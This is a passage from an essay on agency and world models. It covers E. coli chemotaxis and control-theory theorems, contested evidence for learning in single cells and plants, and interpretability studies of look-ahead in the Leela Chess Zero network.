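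The choice of frame is also less arbitrary for agency than for velocity. The ground and the train are equally good frames for measuring velocity, but some frames for agency predict much better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames, though they leave the choice open. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that several interpretations of a system's intentions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that this means giving up on objective measurement. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may be about equally good but denies that this makes the matter subjective, since how well each one predicts is still a fact.

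## Whether a bacterium has a model of its surroundings

Several definitions of agency require a world model, so whether *E. coli* meets them depends on whether it has one. Oliver Sourbut credited it with an internal chemical estimate, which would be a minimal world model, while another commenter in the same LessWrong exchange reserved internal representations for animals. Their disagreement was not about the chemistry. The cell has two candidates for a model: the methyl tags on its receptors, and the activity of CheA, the enzyme attached to those receptors. What each records can be calculated.

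### Adding up errors

Let *a* be the fraction of receptors that are active and *m* the average level of tagging. In a simple model, the enzyme CheR adds tags at a constant rate *k*, and CheB removes them at a rate proportional to activity, so

dm/dt = k − ba

The tags stop changing only when *ba* equals *k*, so activity settles at *k*/*b*. This level does not depend on the concentration of attractant, so activity returns to it in any constant background. Biologists call this perfect adaptation.

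The tags do record the background. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, use a standard model in which

a = 1/(1 + e^f), with f = N(ln L − αm)

apart from a constant. Here *L* is the concentration, *N* measures how strongly the receptors act together, and *α* is the strength of the tags' effect. They take *N* as 6 and *α* as about 2. Suppose that activity is resting at 1/3 when the concentration suddenly rises by 10%. Activity drops to 0.22, and tags start to accumulate. When *m* has risen by about 0.05, it exactly offsets the extra attractant, and activity is back at 1/3. In a constant background, then, activity carries no information about the concentration, while the tags track its logarithm.

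In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified this mechanism as integral feedback, a standard method in control engineering. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* explains the idea: the quantity that corrects the output is proportional to the accumulated error. Here the error is the gap between k/b and the current activity, and adding up the changes in *m* gives

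m(t) = m(0) + b ∫(k/b − a) dt

A car's cruise control shows why this works. If the throttle opening depends only on the current error in speed, the car settles slightly below its target on a long hill, because the controller needs some error to hold the throttle open. A controller that adds up errors over time keeps opening the throttle until the car reaches its target speed.

The result holds only if the rate of tagging does not depend on the number of tags already there. If tags also fell off by themselves at a rate *dm*, activity would settle at (k − dm)/b, which is lower in richer solutions. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that nearly perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

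The same equations show how adaptation helps the cell to climb. Suppose the concentration rises steadily by a fraction *s* per second. Activity can hold steady only if *αm* keeps pace with ln *L*, so *m* must rise at the rate s/α, and

a = k/b − s/(αb)

Activity stays below its resting level by an amount proportional to how fast the concentration is rising. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, describe the loop as a differentiator combined with a filter that smooths rapid fluctuations. They suggest that perfect adaptation can be seen as a consequence of sensing change this way.

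### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a result in control theory, seems to settle whether the cell has a model. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels some kind of disturbance, and keeps doing so when its components vary a little, must contain a part that can generate the same kind of disturbance. Cancelling a regular oscillation requires a part that can oscillate at that frequency, but cancelling a constant disturbance requires only a part that stays constant when left alone, as the tags do once the error is zero.

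In this sense *E. coli* contains an internal model of a constant concentration. The principle describes the kind of change that the loop can cancel, and it does not imply that the cell has a record of where the sugar is or what swimming will do. Adaptation alone is also not enough to infer such a model. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* points out that some systems adapt without integral feedback, for example through an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a stimulus raises the output by one route and lowers it by another.

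A richer internal model of this kind would harm the cell. If the feedback loop could also cancel a steady rise in attractant, activity would return to its resting level during a long climb up the gradient, and the cell would lose the signal that prolongs its runs.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much the cell finds out about its direction. They tracked swimming cells, and used fluorescent proteins to follow CheA's activity in cells stuck to glass while the attractant concentration stepped up and down by 10%. Because a cell's own swimming changes the concentration it meets, even a cell that ignored the attractant would tend to turn just as the concentration stopped rising. To exclude this correlation, the researchers counted only information flowing from the concentration to the cell.

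The relevant information is how fast the concentration is currently changing. CheA carried about 0.035 bits of this information per second in a gradient where the concentration rose by about half over a millimetre, and about 0.002 where it rose by 10% over the same distance. Determining with certainty, before each tumble, whether the cell is moving up or down the gradient would take about one bit per second. But weak signals still help if the cell gets many of them. A signal that correctly indicates the better of two directions 56% of the time carries only about 0.01 bits.

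Mattingly and colleagues also derived the highest drift speed that a given rate of information allows. This maximum increases with the square root of the rate, and 0.01 bits per second is enough for a drift of about 6% of swimming speed. The cells drifted at 66% of the maximum speed for the information they had, so they used most of the information that CheA picked up.

Bacteria pick up much less information about their surroundings than they could. Molecules reach the cell at random, which limits how accurately any detector can measure concentration. At a concentration of one micromole per litre, about 120,000 molecules of aspartate arrive each second. If the concentration rises by 10% per millimetre, swimming up the gradient for one second at 20 micrometres per second adds about 240 to that number, but counts over one second vary at random by about 350. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell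 argued that bacteria come close to this physical limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that in very shallow gradients the signalling protein CheA encodes at most about 1.4% of the information that the arriving molecules provide. The proportion reached about 10% in steeper gradients, where even a poor sensor does fairly well. Most of the loss came from noise in the cell's own signalling. The researchers suggest that better sensing may require too many resources, or may conflict with other requirements such as working over a wide range of concentrations.

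Endres (2026) argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that such losses need not make the cell a poor navigator, because it never estimates the direction of the gradient. Noise makes some runs too short and others too long, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel in the average drift. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* does pick a direction, by comparing concentrations across its body, so noise sends it the wrong way.

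If the bound on drift speed is right, the cancellation must have limits. The bound depends on the square root of the information rate, so for a cell drifting at 66% of the bound, that rate could fall by a little over half before the cell's current speed became impossible. Endres's argument assumes weak responses and independent noise, and Endres calls for experiments that vary the noise directly. But if the argument is even roughly right, *E. coli* navigates without an estimate that one might expect any navigator to need.

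### Activity as a probability

Nakamura and Kobayashi make the best case that the cell has something like a belief. They imagined a cell on a line. It faces either up or down the gradient, reverses at random, and senses the concentration with some noise. They then derived the best possible running estimate of the probability that the cell is heading down. One term updates the estimate with each new reading, and another pulls it back towards a prior probability when nothing changes.

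Without noise, these equations have the same form as the model of the receptors. Activity corresponds to the probability, and the tags correspond to the term that pulls it back. This makes sense of the cell's behaviour, since it should tumble more when it is probably heading down the gradient. Perfect adaptation then corresponds to the probability returning to its prior value.

The best possible estimate requires a particular curve relating activity to the rate of tagging, and *k* − *ba* is a simplified version of that curve. With two numbers adjusted to fit, the curve closely matched one that other researchers had inferred from experiments. The fit gave a prior probability of 0.28 for heading down, so the cell would be acting as if it headed up 72% of the time. That overestimates the figure for the simplified cell described earlier, which spends about 55% of its swimming time heading up.

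The reversal rate also fits badly. The receptors behave as if it were about 0.03 per second, whereas measurements of tumbling imply 0.3 to 1. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in the wild, that *N* may be 15 to 20, or that evolution has optimized the network's structure but not its exact settings. With *α* unchanged, the larger values of *N* would raise the rate inferred from the receptors to only about 0.1 per second.

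The cell's assumptions about reversals and gradients are built into its reaction rates, and it cannot revise them while it swims, so even a perfect match would not mean that it calculates probabilities. An observer could still learn about the bacterium's world from those rates. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove a similar point for an idealized world with *n* states and *m* actions, where an observer who sees an optimal policy gains *n* log *m* bits of information about how the world works.

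### Whether good control requires a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, proves that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible and adds no unnecessary randomness, its action depends only on the state of the system. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that this is much weaker than the claim that any system that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. By the theorem's standard, a device that merely copies its input can be a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, an assumption that *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes.

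Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator must build a model. It has to decide optimally, receive information in at least two batches, and have reason to store as little of the earlier batch as possible. It must also face many possible problems, with the later batch determining which one it has to solve. A scout who surveys a valley in the morning and knows the one question they will be asked that evening can write down just the answer. If the question could be about anything in the valley, the scout's notes must contain everything relevant, and the shortest adequate notes are equivalent to a probability for every possible state of the valley.

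*E. coli* stores information between readings, but when it follows a gradient it always makes the same decision, whether to keep going or tumble. A running comparison of readings is enough for that, so Wentworth's theorem gives no reason to expect a richer model. A driver with a street map is more like the scout, because the same map has to work for many destinations.

### What the bubble gets for free

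A different theorem limits what a controller can achieve without information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely states and zero for a state that is certain. They proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it can respond to the state. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible for a blind controller, whose actions don't depend on the state, and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that the controller's action *C* carries about the state *X*. Each bit of information therefore allows the controller to reduce entropy by at most one extra bit.

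*Proof Explained* gives the reasoning. Whenever a sighted controller chooses a particular action, it does the same thing as a blind controller that always chooses that action, so across those occasions it cannot beat the blind maximum, ΔH(open). Its only advantage is that its choices sort the occasions into groups, which adds at most *I*(*X*; *C*) bits. Each group can have its own mix of starting states, so ΔH(open) has to be the maximum over every possible starting distribution.

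Suppose a bubble is equally likely to start at any of eight depths and always ends at the top. Its entropy falls from 3 bits to zero, but buoyancy alone causes this, whatever the starting depth. All 3 bits belong to ΔH(open), so the bound requires no measurement. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about any system whose own dynamics bring different starting states together.

Suppose that *E. coli* cells are spread evenly along a channel with eight equal sections and sugar at one end. If they bounce off the walls and swim without sensing anything, they stay evenly spread, whatever rule they follow for tumbling. Suppose that cells which sense the sugar end up with half their number in the richest section and the rest spread evenly over the other seven. The entropy of a cell's position has then fallen from 3 bits to about 2.4. If blind swimming could not have reduced the entropy at all,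 the cells must have used at least 0.6 bits of information. The original theorem covers a single action, but it can be applied to each step and the results added. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) also describes comparable results for repeated control. At 0.035 bits per second, CheA would pick up about 21 bits in ten minutes, well above the 0.6-bit minimum, although that information is about changes in concentration and not about position.

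This gives a clearer baseline than Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, since it includes anything a fixed action can achieve. But someone still has to decide what counts as an action. The maze-solving oil droplet, for example, moves in a direction that depends on the acid around it. If its flows count as actions, they carry information about the acid. If they count as part of the surrounding physics, the droplet is like the bubble, with no actions that carry information about its surroundings.

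The theorem also concerns knowledge of the current state, not of how actions change it. *Proof Explained* leaves the question of modelling those dynamics to future work. The imaginary bacterium with reversed motors gets as much information as a normal one and uses it to swim away from its food.

### Doorstops and detectives

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can attribute a model to every successful regulator. They start from a set of "good" combined states of a system and its environment, and look for a smaller set within it that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the system, the observer then lists the environmental states that can go with it in the smaller set, and this list is what the system "believes". They prove that these beliefs always change consistently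 with what the system senses.

A thermostat is a simple example. Suppose it turns a heater on at 18°C and off at 21°C, and the temperature rises by one degree a minute while the heater is on and falls by one degree a minute while it is off. The temperature can then be 18, 19 or 20°C when the heater is on, and 19, 20 or 21°C when it is off. An observer can therefore describe the thermostat as believing that the temperature is in one of these two ranges, and as changing that belief when the temperature reaches either limit.

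The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. Its "belief" therefore never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in is at the other extreme. Like Dennett, Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer chooses the interpretation but the patterns behind it are real.

Their proof applies to systems without randomness, so it does not directly cover a swimming bacterium. It can still be applied informally to the receptors if the goal is to keep their activity near its resting level. Each level of tagging then corresponds to a narrow range of concentrations, and the range shifts as the cell moves. This model is much less trivial than the doorstop's, but it covers only one quantity, at the cell's current location. In this respect, a bubble stuck under a jar is closer to the doorstop than to the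 bacterium.

### Thermometers and stronger tests

One objection to calling any of this a model is that a thermometer also carries information. Its mercury may indicate the temperature far more precisely than the tags indicate a concentration, yet the thermometer doesn't model the weather. A possible answer is that a world model must also help a system choose what it does. A thermometer on a wall doesn't meet this requirement. *E. coli* does, but so does a thermostat, so anyone who wants to exclude the thermostat needs a stronger test.

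| Test | Thermometer | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Driver with a street map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information about its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses it to choose what to do | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can still use it when the stimulus is gone | No | No | For some seconds | Yes |
| Predicts changes before they begin | No | No | No | Often |
| Evaluates an action before trying it | No | No | No | Yes |

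The cell is slightly better than the thermostat at using information about an absent stimulus, a test that a bird passes easily when it returns to food it hid months ago. When attractant disappears, the extra tags remain for a while and affect how much the cell tumbles. But Mattingly and colleagues measured an adaptation time of about ten seconds in 2021, and at that rate only about 5% of the extra tags would be left after half a minute. The tags also don't record where the attractant was, so the cell can't use them to go back.

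To test whether a cell can predict, an experimenter could give it the same pulse of attractant every 20 seconds for an hour and then leave one out. A cell with a model of the rhythm would change its tumbling at about the time the missing pulse was due. The simple model of tagging predicts no such change, because nothing in it can keep time with the pulses. In a steady gradient, though, the cell may have little use for prediction. Mattingly and colleagues found that the ideal response for a run-and-tumble swimmer depends only on how fast the concentration is changing now.

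## Whether bacteria and plants learn from consequences

According to one definition, an agent must be able to learn which of its actions lead to a later reward. Researchers have reported learning in bacteria, plants and protists (mostly single-celled organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as *Paramecium*). But they use "learning" for several kinds of change, and each needs different evidence.

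| Kind of change | What happens | What an experimenter has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | A past stimulus affects the present response | The stimulus is still acting |
| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus declines | The organism is tired or damaged |
| Association between stimuli | One stimulus comes to trigger the response to another that accompanied it | Either stimulus alone makes the organism more responsive |
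| Learning from outcomes | An action becomes more or less common because of what followed it | The outcome would have had the same effect whatever the organism did |

The deferred reward criterion requires learning from outcomes that arrive some time after the action. Psychologists call learning from outcomes operant learning, and learning to associate stimuli classical learning. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims that plants are conscious, describes operant learning as the more advanced of the two.

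### Bacteria that anticipate

The methyl tags on *E. coli*'s receptors hold a memory of a few seconds, but its genes reflect a much longer history. When the bacterium enters a mammal's gut, the temperature rises before oxygen runs low. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported that warming alone shifts the cell's gene activity towards the pattern that suits low oxygen. Amir Mitchell and colleagues described a similar case in 2009. *E. coli* usually encounters the sugar lactose before maltose in the gut, and lactose partly switches on the genes for using maltose, but maltose does not switch on the genes for using lactose.

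This resembles a dog salivating at a sound that precedes food, except that even a cell that has never been in a gut responds this way. Both groups also bred bacteria in conditions that broke the usual sequence. When more oxygen followed warming, the link between the two responses weakened within about a hundred generations. When lactose came without maltose for 500 generations, the anticipatory response to lactose declined. Natural selection made these changes, so the lineage learned the association without any individual cell having to. *Associative learning in plants* (Cvrčková and Konrádová, 2022) accordingly cites Mitchell's work as possible evidence of learning in microbial populations.

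In principle, a single cell could store an association too. Suppose a cell normally responds only to signal B, but has a gene that switches on only when signals A and B are both present. If the gene's protein keeps the gene on and makes the cell respond to A as well, then after one pairing the cell would respond to A even without B. Fernando, Liekens and colleagues (2009), in *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, argue that reactions inside cells can implement learning circuits because chemistry can, in principle, carry out any computation. Chis Ciure and Levin describe gene networks in which one input can trigger the output alone after the two inputs have been stimulated together. Those results come from computer simulations and don't show that any living cell learns this way.

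The imagined circuit also keeps no record of the cell's actions. To learn from delayed rewards, the cell would need a chemical version of the eligibility trace, the fading record of recent actions that reinforcement learning programs keep. The known chemotaxis machinery of *E. coli* has no such record.

### Memory and habituation without nerves

Plants can combine stimuli over time much as *E. coli* does. In *Plants sum and subtract stimuli over different timescales* (2023), Mathieu Rivière and Yasmine Meroz studied how earlier tilts affect the way wheat seedlings bend in response to gravity. The seedlings added together stimuli that came close together, but responded to the difference between stimuli that were further apart. This is evidence that they have short-term memory and compare past and present stimuli, but not that they learn from the results of bending.

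Plants also have longer memories. Many flower only after a cold winter, which they record through chemical changes that affect gene activity. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) considers defining memory broadly as the capacity to retain information about earlier experiences. Under that definition, the evidence for plant memory is strong, but *E. coli*'s tags also count as memory.

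The best-studied example of habituation in a single cell is in *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond protist about a millimetre long that anchors itself and filters food from the water. A tap makes it contract into a ball, and it needs about a minute to extend again. After repeated mild taps it stops contracting, but a stronger tap still makes it contract, so the cell is not simply exhausted.

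A store of some chemical that fills and leaks can produce this behaviour. Suppose each tap adds 1 unit, a tenth of the store drains away between taps, and the cell becomes less likely to contract as the store fills. The store holds 1 unit after one tap, 1.9 after two and 8.8 after twenty, and it empties during a long rest. But *Stentor* habituates faster in a second series of taps, even when it has rested long enough to respond to the first of them about as strongly as before. An empty store would fill just as it did the first time, so the cell must also have some memory that fades more slowly.

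*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) investigates the mechanism using two drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. In animals such drugs tend to impair lasting memories, but the treated *Stentor* habituated faster. Gadye reports in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* that the cell may store the memory by tagging existing proteins, and may have more resources for this when it isn't making new ones. According to UCSF's *No brain required* (2026), the machinery resembles that of neurons. A shared mechanism does not imply the same kind of learning, since neurons also take part in simple habituation.

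An experiment with the slime mould *Physarum* controls well for fatigue. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that the organism had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food, and that it became less reluctant to cross over five days. It remained reluctant to cross a bridge containing caffeine, and other slime moulds accustomed to caffeine still avoided quinine. General tiredness or a loss of sensitivity to all chemicals would have affected the responses to both.

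The standard example in plants is *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaflets when touched or shaken. The physicist and philosopher Gustav Fechner noticed in 1848 that it reacts more slowly to frequent touches (*G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings*). In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted plants a short distance onto a soft base. The plants stopped folding their leaflets but folded them again when the researchers shook the pots, which is evidence against exhaustion as the cause. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* reports that the effect lasted 28 days.

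Folded leaflets catch less light, and a contracted *Stentor* can't feed. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains habituation as a way to avoid such defensive responses when a stimulus is probably harmless. Gagliano's plants habituated more readily in dim light, where folding deprives a plant of a larger share of the energy it can collect. They may have learned from this consequence, but dim light could also speed up habituation directly, without the plant registering any loss from folding. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how much energy a plant loses each time it folds while giving every plant the same total light.

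### Associations in single cells

For most of the twentieth century, biologists generally accepted that single cells could habituate but not form associations. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) propose reconsidering this view in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, mainly because of neglected work by the psychologist Beatrice Gelber in the 1950s and 1960s.

Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria into a drop of water containing *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. Later she dipped in a clean wire, and the cells gathered around it. The Scientist's *Infographic* describes two control groups that did not gather: cells trained with a bare wire, and cells given no wire or food during training. Critics objected that the trained cells might have been following bacteria left in the water rather than remembering the food. Gershman told The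 Scientist, in *Can single cells learn*, that the criticism stuck because it fitted what people already assumed about cells.

Gelber's experiment meets two requirements of the deferred reward test. The cells had to swim to the wire to eat, so their movement affected whether they got food, and the final test used no food. However, the food came as soon as they arrived. The cells could also have associated the wire with food without learning anything about the effect of swimming. A better control would be a partner cell that received the same food at the same times wherever it swam.

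Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, studied single cells of a related species. An electric shock makes the cell jerk backwards and spin. When a vibration preceded the shock, the cells increasingly reacted to the vibration. Cells that received the same number of vibrations and shocks, but never together, showed no lasting increase. Fernando and colleagues caution that the experiment did not rule out some forms of sensitization, in which stimulation makes the cell react more strongly without storing an association. The shocks came regardless of what the cell did, so this was at most classical conditioning.

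De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, studied a different response, the direction in which cells crawl. Their amoebae normally crawl towards the negative electrode in an electric field. After the researchers had combined the field with an attractive chemical near the positive electrode, many cells crawled towards that electrode even without the chemical. The cells changed direction rather than only becoming more active, but this is again an association between two stimuli.

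The newest results come from *Stentor*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes experiments by Gershman and colleagues in which cells received a weak tap, then a strong one a second later, every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs, the cells were contracting at the weak tap, but this response faded as the pairs continued. Gershman thinks this is associative learning, which would mean that such learning may have evolved before brains. The rise and fall is unusual, since habituation alone would produce only a fall. But the strong taps might also have made the cells temporarily more sensitive to any tap, so the crucial comparison is with cells that receive both kinds of tap at unrelated times.

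This set-up could easily be adapted to test learning from outcomes. The apparatus could cancel the strong tap whenever a cell contracted at the weak one, while a partner cell received the same taps as the first regardless of what it did. If the first cell contracted more often than its partner, the likely reason would be that contracting prevented the strong tap. *Paramecium* may already have passed a similar test. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* cites work in which electric shocks trained it to distinguish light from dark, and in such an experiment the cell's swimming can determine when it gets a shock. But the shock is immediate, so even a clear success would not show learning from deferred reward.

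Many of these findings have been replicated only a few times. In a 2021 review, Loy and colleagues found that associative learning in *E. coli* and protists had clear limits and that some of the experiments did not replicate. Chis Ciure and Levin, who discuss the review, accept that the experiments are difficult but are more optimistic about the field.

### Peas and a fan

The strongest claim that plants learn by association comes from Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each in a Y-shaped tube that would eventually force it to grow left or right. Each seedling had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session, a small fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes, and 60 minutes after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the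 fan, and for others it was always in the opposite arm. The researchers switched the arms between sessions so the seedlings couldn't rely on a fixed side.

On the fourth day, Gagliano and colleagues tested 26 seedlings with the fan but no light. They placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned what the fan predicted would grow away from where it had last received light. In the same-arm group 8 of 13 did so, as did 9 of 13 in the opposite-arm group. All 19 seedlings without a fan grew towards where they had last received light. In a second experiment, 11 of 18 seedlings trained during their usual daytime grew towards where the fan predicted light, but seedlings trained at other times did not do so reliably.

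These results clearly differ from those of the undisturbed seedlings, but the evidence that the fan guided the seedlings is much weaker than the evidence that it affected them. The fan might have disrupted the response to light and left the seedlings to grow left or right at random. In that case, 17 or more of the 26 would still have grown the "learned" way about 8% of the time. Adding the daytime seedlings from the second experiment gives 28 of 44, and random growth would produce at least that many about 5% of the time.

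Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with larger groups and an observer who didn't know how each plant had been trained. Markel could count only 203 of the 320 plants in the main groups, because many grew too quickly or too slowly to enter an arm on the right day. The fan made no significant difference in either group. But undisturbed plants grew only slightly more often towards where the light had last been, which made any learning harder to detect.

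Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, argue that a light that doesn't reliably attract plants can't train them, just as Pavlov couldn't have trained dogs with food that didn't make them salivate. They suspect that stray light in Markel's crowded cabinet caused the random growth. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, replies that the light inside each tube was far brighter than any leak. Markel instead finds it surprising that every undisturbed seedling in the original study grew toward a light shown for a single hour, after earlier light from the other side. In *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, bending has barely begun after an hour.

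Other differences might matter too. Markel used a different variety of pea, and Cvrčková and Konrádová point out that the two laboratories grew their seedlings under lamps with different mixtures of colours. They add that if learning depends on such details, it may not be very important to plants in nature. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* identifies 11 practical obstacles to repeating the work. The lab, at the University of Murcia, plans to repeat it using the original method, seeds from the original team and time-lapse photography. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, a record of replications, lists only Markel's attempt, which it classes as failed.

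Even a perfect replication would not show learning from consequences, because the light came on regardless of how the seedlings grew. The seedlings did not reach the fork until training was over, so they made no choice during training that could be rewarded with light.

In *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025) exposed plants to ultrasound and simulated drought together, then to only one of the two five days later. In three of the four genes they tracked, the single stimulus produced the change in activity they expected from the other. They interpret this as evidence that the plants had associated the two stimuli, but the first treatment might instead have made those genes easier for any stress to trigger. The study also doesn't test whether plants learn from consequences, because neither stimulus depended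 on anything the plants did.

### An experiment that could settle the question for a plant

To test whether a plant learns from outcomes, experimenters would have to give it a series of choices. A pea seedling could grow up a dim tube with many forks, each with identical left and right arms. Six hours after its tip entered a left arm, it would get an hour of bright light from directly above. Six hours after its tip entered a right arm, its roots would get a dose of nitrate, a nutrient it also needs. Experimenters would swap the rewards for half the plants. Since overhead light favours neither arm and no cue, such as a fan, marks either one, a plant could learn only by linking each reward to the direction in which it had bent.

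Each plant would need a partner that received light and nitrate whenever the first plant did, regardless of which arm the partner's own tip entered. Any difference in how the two plants chose would then arise because only the first plant's choices had consequences.

After several forks, the experimenters would change the value of one reward by giving half the plants, in a straight section of tube, enough light that more would not help, and the other half all the nitrate they could use. At the next fork, neither arm would bring any reward. A plant that had learned what each arm led to should favour the arm for the reward it still lacked, while one that had learned nothing should choose that arm about half the time. If 70% of plants chose it, experimenters would need to count about 50 plants to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and start with about 80 to allow for losses like Markel's.

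This is the strict form of the test, like making a food unappealing to a rat before returning its lever. In a more lenient version, only left arms would bring light at first, then only right arms, and then the light would stop. A plant that learns from deferred reward should switch to the right after experiencing the change and keep favouring it for at least a fork or two in the dark, while its partner should not.

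A positive result in either version would be hard to explain as habituation or as an association between fan and light. A negative result would be less decisive, because if a seedling took two days to reach each fork, it would make only about ten choices in three weeks, and even a rat might not learn much from ten lever presses.

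## Search and world models inside neural networks

A trained neural network consists of millions or billions of weights adjusted by training, with no labelled search procedure or scoring rule like those in a conventional chess program. In 2022, Oliver Sourbut wrote in *Deliberation Everywhere* that it was unclear whether any AI system had learned to deliberate, rather than following a procedure for weighing options that its programmers had written. Researchers have since looked for plans inside networks that play chess, push boxes around a maze and write rhyming verse.

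### Reading activations and changing them

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as where a chess piece will be two moves later. If the predictions are accurate, the activations probably contain that information. But the probe might be computing the answer itself, so researchers often train another probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two.

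Even a good probe can't show that the network uses the information it detects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, although the task requires no planning. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check the output. Biologists do something similar when they remove a protein from *E. coli* and watch how the bacteria swim.

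### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a conventional search program that tries out moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network, run without the search program, has learned to look ahead. The network receives a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. By Sourbut's loose definition, these probabilities already amount to very basic deliberation, but the designers built in the list of moves, so the network did not have to learn it.

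The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the stronger network solved and a weaker one did not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player gives checkmate with a rook. The researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that affected the stronger network but hardly affected the weaker one. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one square at a time.

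The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from squares not directly involved averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to about 37%. A probe could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

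A chess rule of thumb such as "attack two pieces at once" depends only on the current position, so it would not explain why the landing square of a later move matters so much. Search requires comparing different lines of play as well as looking ahead along one. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network makes such comparisons.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. The network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Replacing the activations on the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, which would be expected if the network were comparing the two. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. However, Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, in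 which the network has learned to recognize whole combinations, including their later moves.

### Solutions that the network does not play

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network chose a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

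They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves. A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had given the last layers a general preference for safe play. When they changed the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a broader set of puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before.

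This is awkward for a definition based on search. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a system searches for options that score well, but they don't address what happens if another part of the system overrules the result. An observer who relied on Leela's ability to look ahead would mispredict its moves in these positions.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

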